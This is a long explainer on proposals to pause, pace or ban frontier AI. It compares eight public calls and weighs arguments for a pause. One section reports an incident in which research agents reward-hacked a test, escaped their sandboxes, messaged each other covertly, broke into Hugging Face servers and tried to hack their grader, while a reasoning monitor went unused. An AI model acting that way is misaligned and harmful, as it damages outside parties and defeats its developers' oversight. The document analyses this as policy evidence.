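# Pausing Frontier AI: What "Stopping the Race" Would Mean Without an Agreed Definition

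## How is frontier AI made, and who is racing whom?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build such models. Campaigners, legislators and some of the companies' leaders want that work to stop, pause or slow down, a demand often shortened to "stop the race".

Suppose Anna and Ben both want to stop the race. Anna wants governments to ban the largest training runs, where a training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves a model. Ben accepts large runs but wants companies to use less AI in designing the next AI. If a company cancels its biggest run and starts using its existing models for AI research around the clock, it does what Anna wants and the opposite of what Ben wants. They could therefore sign the same petition to stop the race and then disagree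 about whether the company had honoured it.

### From chips to a finished model

Frontier AI developers fill data centres with specialised chips, which they use for research, for training and for running finished models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These five do not account for most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at around 20% to 30% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the Google and Meta laboratories at roughly another 15%. A halt to chip production or data-centre building would therefore affect much more than frontier training. Its effect would also be delayed, because the chips already installed would keep working. Chip shortages can eventually slow developers,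 though. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips.

Next, workers collect, clean and filter the data. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so that later predictions improve a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this process is repeated over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Anna's ban would apply mainly to pretraining.

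In post-training, developers shape and strengthen what the pretrained model can do. They train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training has usually needed less computing power than pretraining but more human labour.

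Experts disagree about how much a halt to pretraining alone would achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, both of which would continue. OpenAI, by contrast, has described a process in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. On that view, halting pretraining would stop surprising new abilities from appearing. But OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that step-by-step reasoning drastically increased capability without making models any better at prediction. A halt to pretraining would therefore probably slow progress a good deal but not stop it.

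Developers often use a trained model inside the company before anyone outside can use it. They have it write code and run experiments, some of them for the next model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Outsiders see little of this stage, which is the one Ben cares about. A company can restrict it separately from the other stages. For example, Anthropic has publicly said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

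Release comes next, and there are two main ways to do it. A company can keep the weights private and give customers access to the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a halt to releases only works if it comes before publication. Such a halt also wouldn't restrict training or internal use, so a company could fully comply and still have a much stronger model internally a year later.

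The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model, and it happens every time a user asks a question. Reasoning models use more computing during inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this improves their answers. Software can also add to a model's abilities by giving it a web browser, a memory and other tools. Developers also keep adjusting released models without repeating pretraining. Halting inference would mean switching off products that people already use, a far larger demand than Anna's or Ben's.

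### Training compute

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and it is slippery. People use it for the chips themselves, for the speed at which the chips calculate, and for the total amount of calculation that went into a model. The last of these is training compute. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (With "per second" after it, the same abbreviation gives a speed.)

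Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 200,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would together complete 8 × 10¹⁹ per second and reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) in about ten weeks. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at that size. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 24 times less.

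Larger training runs than those publicly known may well have taken place, since Epoch AI marks its Grok 4 figure as speculative and has no figure for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The overall trend is clearer than the individual figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI found from 38 models that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs rather than more or better chips, so a limit on chips alone would leave developers free to train for longer. Because training compute is a number, lawmakers can base rules on it, and several proposals do.

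### AI that builds AI

Ben's worry has a name, recursive self-improvement: AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It comes in degrees.

In the partial form, AI systems do much of the work of AI development while people still choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as moving toward this form, with its Claude models writing most of its new code by May 2026. The work left to people limits how much faster development can go, a constraint computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 10%, the whole would go only ten times faster.

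In the full form, AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement, so people no longer limit the pace. It depends instead on how much compute the systems have and how quickly they find more efficient methods. Anthropic and OpenAI define this form slightly differently. Anthropic imagines that people no longer do the research but still oversee and check it, while OpenAI describes a process with no human oversight. A company could therefore reach the full form by Anthropic's definition and truthfully deny having reached it by OpenAI's.

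### Three things people call "the race"

One race is between companies. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars, only five companies can spend that much, and the contest that matters most is between OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He runs Anthropic and was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to understate the gap. Still, employees of rival firms describe the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition on slowing down, and that the signatories said no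 laboratory could ease off alone.

Another race is between the United States and China, for which the estimates are more numerous and less consistent. Amodei says in the same passage that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks only and found two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind.

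Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind, as given above, on CAISI's tests, some of which are unpublished. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, which is a good reason to prefer its number, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI sees the gap widening, while the index of the private testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3%, but converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

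The apparent gap between US and Chinese AI also depends on when it is measured. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because US companies had released newer models. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months because of tighter control over rented chips and better defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

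All of these comparisons use models that testers could access. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they understate the American lead by about two months, because US companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, a US slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Six to twelve months remains a fair summary of the lead for late 2026, as a range of estimates for released models. Losing six weeks is small compared with that range, but large for a company whose domestic rival is a few months behind.

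The remaining sense of "race" is a rush towards a goal, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. This kind of race can continue after a contest between rivals ends. If a government merged every American laboratory into a single project, those companies would no longer be racing each other, but the project could still head for superintelligence as fast as before. Amodei has made the word more ambiguous with his "Race to the Top", meaning setting an example of responsible practice that market pressure then spreads to other firms. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to run this other race, and so draws its competitors into both.

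### Pause, pacing, ban

A pause is a halt, intended to be temporary, to a stated AI activity. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, though it may name conditions for lifting it. A conditional pause is a promise to pause if the other leading developers credibly do the same. Anthropic has made such a promise, provided it can verify that the others have stopped.

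As ChinaTalk notes, withholding a finished model from the public is not pacing under this definition, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. Everyday usage is looser. When Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, Amodei called it a delay and discussed it under the heading of pacing. StanislavKrym's title describes pretraining as "paused". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also calls it a pause, and adds that smaller-scale research inside the company continued. More precisely, Anthropic paused the pretraining of one model while it continued to develop AI.

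## What do the calls to stop, pause or pace AI ask for?

Between March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, campaigners, company employees and one chief executive published at least eight prominent calls to stop, pause or slow frontier AI. The calls differ on which activity would stop, who would have to stop, what would trigger the halt, how long it would last and who would check compliance. News reports often treat them as one demand despite these differences.

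### The six-month pause of 2023

The first of these calls was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. Independent experts would audit compliance with those protocols, but the institute did not say who would check that the training itself had stopped.

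It also said that it was not asking for a halt to all AI development, only for "stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger models that nobody can predict. If the target was a race towards size, a company could still have trained a smaller model that beat GPT-4 through better data or post-training. The demand itself would have forbidden this, because it concerned a model's power, not its size. The institute also urged labs to make their existing systems more accurate and robust, which can easily make them more powerful too.

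"More powerful than GPT-4" was clear as a rough instruction not to start the next, bigger model, but companies could not hold each other to that limit because nobody outside OpenAI could measure it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute. The Future of Life Institute itself pointed out in its newsletter that OpenAI's report departed from the norm by giving no details about the model. Rivals therefore had no number to stay below. Epoch AI later published a figure for GPT-4's training compute, but it is an outside estimate.

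A published number would have solved only part of the problem, because "powerful" covers many abilities. A rival's model might do better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at translation. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on a range of exams, so a rival could at least have compared a finished model with it. But the institute wanted to stop the training, before there was a finished model to test. A company can choose the compute for a training run in advance, but it can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

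The letter did not lead to a pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

### The 2023 debate about the word "pause"

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they still disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, whether it would make things better or worse, and when it should start and end. They broadly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and enforce the ban by monitoring chips.

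Nobody argued for the six-month pause the letter requested. Most people expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the labs could have observed the pause without changing their plans.

Some people also objected that a pause would create a "compute overhang". Chips would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended companies might make one sudden jump instead of the gradual progress that lets researchers find problems early. For a six-month pause, this jump looks fairly small. Even if training compute kept growing fivefold a year throughout the pause, a company that resumed after six months would use about 2.2 times as much as before (the square root of five). After two years it would use 25 times as much, so the objection is much stronger against long pauses.

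Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers would have advanced models to study. It would last about as long as the lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, for instance, Western companies could stop for slightly less than two years. This plan requires knowing when the danger is close and how large the lead is, and experts still disagree about the lead. To settle the timing, a 2023 paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, suggested that all frontier developers pause certain research and development if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

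David Manheim wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for new frontier models, and a pause could last until governments had set one up. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which makes most sense if AI systems could fool a regulator or cause a disaster while still being tested. Nora Belrose opposed any pause and expected, among other harms, that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by building a model that has fewer parameters than GPT-4 but uses them more efficiently.

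Manheim wrote afterwards that the terms had been surprisingly misleading, and that many opponents were arguing against something supporters did not want. This is plausible, since a participant who supported "a pause" could have meant stopping that week or several years later, and for six months or for decades.

### PauseAI and the Statement on Superintelligence

One way to close Belrose's loophole is to use several measures at once, as the campaign group PauseAI (2024) did in its treaty proposal. The proposal kept the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" but defined it to mean any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, was trained using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The last criterion would cover a small but efficient model.

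But Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systems more powerful than GPT-4 would include GPT-4 itself. The test of expected capability again depends on forecasting, and it doesn't specify whose forecast counts.

PauseAI wants all UN member states to sign a treaty creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to deploy models and to start new training runs above a set size, such as one billion parameters, which is far smaller than GPT-4. They could train general systems beyond the GPT-4 line only if someone could guarantee their safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case the pause would become a ban. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

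The headline demand in PauseAI (2025) concerned training "the most powerful general AI systems" and no longer mentioned GPT-4. In 2026 PauseAI described its public ask as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development". Dropping GPT-4 made sense, since the largest known training run by mid-2026 used about 50 times 10²⁵ FLOP. But "development" is broader than "training" and plausibly includes research on better methods and the use of AI to do that research.

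The Future of Life Institute also changed its target in October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute did not specify who would impose the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

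It is also unclear what the prohibition would stop today. A narrow reading requires no change until a project comes close to superintelligence. On a wider reading, any company that has adopted the goal of building superintelligence is already developing it, and the institute says many leading AI companies have that goal. Those companies would have to stop now, or perhaps just describe their goal differently.

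Supporters have not agreed on a label for the prohibition either. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense. "Global ban" seems the best label, since the prohibition has no planned end.

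The same person can also call for both a ban on superintelligence and a pause on something else. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that US Senator Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and had again called for a pause on advanced AI development.

### Stopping if the others stop

In March 2026 the protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted each chief executive to commit to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors ensuring compliance. This is a conditional pause, so a lab whose chief executive made the commitment could still start a record-breaking training run until every other lab met the condition. Futurism reported that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development",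 but exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) correctly described a conditional pause.

The wording of the demand has changed from march to march. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because he admired the simplicity of the demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) quoted the condition as every other *major* lab doing the same, with no mention of auditors. The organiser, Trazzi (2026), announced that march in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* with the condition "every other major AI company (and China)". Under the wording used in March, one small lab anywhere could prevent the pause from ever starting, and under Trazzi's July wording, a Chinese government project could do so even if every company had stopped.

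In September Trazzi called another march, this time to ask San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause on frontier model development in the city. That demand does not depend on what other labs do, and a city government could not stop a lab in London or Beijing. Trazzi also called it a "full pacing".

Campaigns with similar slogans can also make quite different demands. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) collects signatures for a declaration that puts people at the centre of AI development, and the campaign page does not mention halting training.

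Anthropic published its own version in June 2026. It wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development, and that it would help build the systems needed to verify such a pause. If those systems existed, Anthropic "expect[s]" that it would slow down or pause, provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Trazzi objects that this is not a commitment. He is right about the wording, because if Anthropic didn't pause under those conditions, it would have made a wrong forecast rather than broken a promise.

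Anthropic asked for the ability to pause. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it reported that Anthropic had advocated a pause if several labs in several countries agreed to stop. Anthropic also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it didn't specify any of the three.

### Pacing

The next call, Pacing the Frontier (2026), had been signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies when it appeared in July. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace the frontier of automated AI development". If the government agreed, AI development would not slow down as a direct result. The tools would have to be developed, and someone would then have to decide whether to use them.

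The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it asked for preparation for coordination, not a change of pace now. But ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, described the staff as urging the government to slow AI development. OpenAI was vaguer than its employees, saying in a post quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

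The employees were worried about automated AI development, as Ben is in the earlier example. Anna's solution, a ban on large training runs, would not directly address this concern.

Amodei signed the employees' statement, then went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them.

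Amodei proposed that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, but said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that companies had taken that time, and Anthropic immediately committed to using such evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

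The "adequate time" procedure might not produce the outcome of slower capability growth, because a company whose safety work went quickly could follow it without slowing much.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Some participants in the 2023 debate made the same argument for waiting. He believes that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

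That month, state lawmakers used the same word for a more demanding request. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately and to cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

The last of the eight calls, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, has the largest potential audience. It is a petition led by YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscriptions between them. Signatories call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Under the campaign's plan, governments would also track AI chips, enforce an unspecified "speed limit" through an agreement that includes the United States and China, and create a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

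Team Human says it demands only a slowdown, but it also joins the call for nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. This would be a ban, and it would arguably apply earlier than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, since an AI could be smarter than humans without far exceeding them at nearly everything. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) warned readers not to treat the calls that the campaign links to as the same, because people who agree that AI needs controls may still want different ones.

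### The eight calls compared

| Call | What stops or slows | Who must act | Trigger | Duration | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | All AI labs; governments if labs don't | None: starts at once | At least six months | Not stated |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training general AI beyond any of three limits; deployment without approval | All UN member states, by treaty | None: starts at once | Until safety is guaranteed, perhaps for ever | An international agency |
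| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
| Stop The AI Race, March 2026 | Developing frontier models | Every lab, after a public promise | Every other lab credibly stops | Not stated | Independent auditors |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier AI development, slowed or paused | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Others verifiably do the same; the rest left open | Temporary; length not stated | Developers verify one another; adjudicator left open |
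| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet; tools to pace automated AI development | The US government, with international partners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Growth of capabilities; training continues | Frontier companies, then governments | Already met, in his view | Hopes to gain a year or two | Embedded outside evaluators |
| Team Human, autumn 2026 | AI development, slowed | The US, China and other major nations | Not stated | Not stated | An international watchdog |

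A frontier company could cancel its next large pretraining run in late 2026 but continue to post-train its existing models and release the improved versions.

The cancellation fits the spirit of the 2023 letter, which raised concerns about ever-larger models. But post-training is a form of training, and the company's models surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so under the letter's wording the company is still doing what the institute wanted to stop. The company more clearly fails to meet the terms of PauseAI's proposal, because its models exceed the compute limit and it releases them without an agency's approval.

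Stop the AI Race asked the company for a promise, which it has not made. Even if it had made one and every other lab had stopped, post-training that made its models more powerful would break the promise as Trazzi worded it in July. Amodei would not have required the cancellation. He would look at whether evaluators work inside the company and whether it takes enough time over safeguards. A rival that met those conditions could start an enormous training run and still be pacing, while this company might not be pacing despite the cancellation.

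Anthropic's June text, the employees' statement and Team Human's petition call for coordination or government action, which one company cannot provide by cancelling a training run. Many of Team Human's supporters would probably still welcome the cancellation. On the narrow reading of the Statement on Superintelligence, the company complies with it, but it was already complying before it cancelled anything.

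A partial halt of this kind could backfire. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, considered temporarily banning large training runs while leaving post-training, better algorithms and new hardware unrestricted. His post *We're not ready* warns that after such a ban ended, progress might be much faster than if there had never been one, and the international race more intense. The company could also move the chips it had set aside for pretraining to automated AI research, which the employees wanted tools to control.

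All eight calls concern new, more capable systems, and none includes switching off the AI products people already use. Nearly all also treat coordination as necessary, although Amodei had Anthropic take its first step alone. Someone can therefore support several calls without contradiction, as Amodei did when he signed the employees' statement and then published his own plan.

In practice, these calls conflict. A company that trains a much stronger model, with evaluators on site and time set aside for safety work, is doing what Amodei proposes and what PauseAI wants governments to forbid. PauseAI wants training to stop at once, Stop the AI Race would have a company wait until the other labs had stopped, and the employees wanted tools before anyone decided whether to stop. The Future of Life Institute's original pause could have ended in September 2023, while PauseAI's might never end.

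## Would there be a case for a pause if nobody were racing?

Suppose one company builds all the world's frontier AI and nobody else, in China or anywhere, could catch up for decades. The company would still have customers and investors, and it might still be in a hurry to reach superintelligence. An argument for a pause that still works in this world doesn't depend on a race between companies or countries.

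Most arguments for a pause would still hold if nobody were racing. The one that clearly fails is that competition makes developers cut safety work. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that races reward speed and so encourage shortcuts. A company that spends an extra month on tests can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Without rivals, it would earn some revenue a month later but keep its customers.

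Others make a weaker version of this argument. Amodei writes that a commercial race can make the risks of AI "more acute", and Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, write that competitive pressure could worsen the risk of losing control. In this version, the risks exist even without a race, so a pause would be less urgent if nobody were racing but would still serve a purpose.

### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

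Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their developers did not intend and fail to stop. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack that helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In many tasks, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and they also found ways to reach the internet through it.

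In July OpenAI gave the models a very hard hacking test, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Over several days, without being told to, they broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

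OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to four patterns:

- They did reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the developer did not intend, in this case by looking for the answers.
- They kept going on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.
- They communicated without permission.
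- They adopted goals from one another. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI also criticises its own precautions. It had software to monitor the models' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant these signs were.

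OpenAI doesn't list competition among the causes. But would a company without rivals have avoided the incident?

A developer with no rivals would probably have seen much of the same behaviour from its agents. Reward hacking predates the current competition. OpenAI's example is a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. A lone developer would presumably also use reinforcement learning, set tests that its models can't pass, and turn safeguards down to find out what the models can do.

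Competition explains the missing precautions better. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. A lone developer can have deadlines too, but it loses much less by postponing them.

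Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. These companies compete with OpenAI, so we would expect this whether the cause is competition or the technology itself. The differences between companies are more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, because of bad security and sloppy training, though he thought the others were not much better. If he is right, companies under similar pressure got somewhat different results, so pressure can't be the whole explanation.

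Two other critics blame faults that a company without rivals could easily have. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, blames a culture of fixing problems only once they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed and a government that did nothing. Competition seems to explain part of why OpenAI's precautions were thin, but little of why the agents behaved as they did.

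Some objections to a pause would apply even if nobody were racing. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argues in The Blaze (2026) that the incidents show specific engineering failures. He says developers can isolate their tests, restrict access, improve monitoring and train models to respect boundaries while capabilities advance. In his view, Amodei is free to slow down but shouldn't enlist governments to make everyone else do it.

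There is some evidence against this. Researchers from the evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Frenkel and colleagues write that in September OpenAI revealed its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. Engineering may still solve the problem, but this failure suggests that the fixes take longer than a few weeks, and models may improve faster than that. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

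The risk of losing control is a reason to slow down even without a race. But a company with no rivals could stop whenever it liked, so a law forcing it to stop would be justified only if the company might misjudge the danger or accept risks that fall mostly on other people. The incident gives some support to both concerns, since OpenAI missed early warning signs and Hugging Face, which had no say in the test, suffered the intrusion.

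### The public's say, concentrated power and jobs

Another argument for a pause is that a few companies shouldn't make such large decisions for everyone. When Senator Sanders announced a bill on data centres in March 2026, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy, democracy and the future of humanity (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Amodei, who runs one of the companies, agrees that society must have a say and thinks pacing would give the public more time to deliberate.

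The argument about who may decide gets stronger with a single developer, because a government or customer that disliked the company's choices could no longer turn to another. It would also apply if the AI were safe. But it supports a pause that a legislature votes for better than one that executives agree on among themselves, which gives the public little say. If the public did have a say, it might choose faster development.

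The concern about concentrated power also grows when there is only one developer. In *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the push to put AI into everything lets companies concentrate power "in a way we've never seen before". Fist and Khan describe one way this could happen. If AI research speeds up, the usual delay between internal use and release would put a company further ahead of everyone else, which could give it a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. As a historical comparison, they cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala.

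If only one company were building frontier AI, it's less clear that a pause would help. Halting training would leave that company as the only owner of frontier AI. Halting only releases would make things worse, because it would widen the gap between the company's own models and everyone else's. At best, a pause would give legislators time to regulate the company or break it up.

Job losses don't require a race either, because employers could replace staff with a monopolist's AI. They might do so more slowly, since a monopolist can charge more. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that companies first have to build products, reorganise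 work and deal with regulation, which takes time. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, agreed in May 2026 that the figures so far fit their view. US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable.

The slow spread of AI also limits how much a halt to training could protect workers. If companies take years to adopt existing models, they could replace workers with those models throughout the pause.

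### The data centre moratorium

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted their bill to address nearly all of these concerns, along with the electricity use and local effects of data centres. Sanders's office described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the bill would halt the construction of data centres rather than AI development itself.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an AI data centre is a site, or a group of connected sites, under common ownership or control that meets at least one of these conditions:

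- It develops or runs AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts of power, and either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or can cool its hardware with liquid, by piping it to individual components or by submerging them.

Twenty megawatts is enough for 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. An inspector can check these figures without knowing what the computers are doing. But the second condition would also cover a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. The first condition has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale", so the owner of a small site full of AI chips couldn't be sure whether the law applied.

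Once the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one, but existing centres could keep running. A developer could therefore begin the largest training run in history the next day if it had enough chips installed, perhaps freeing some by serving fewer customers for a while. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If the term includes replacing old chips with new ones, as it plausibly does, the moratorium would slow training increasingly over the years without ever forbidding it.

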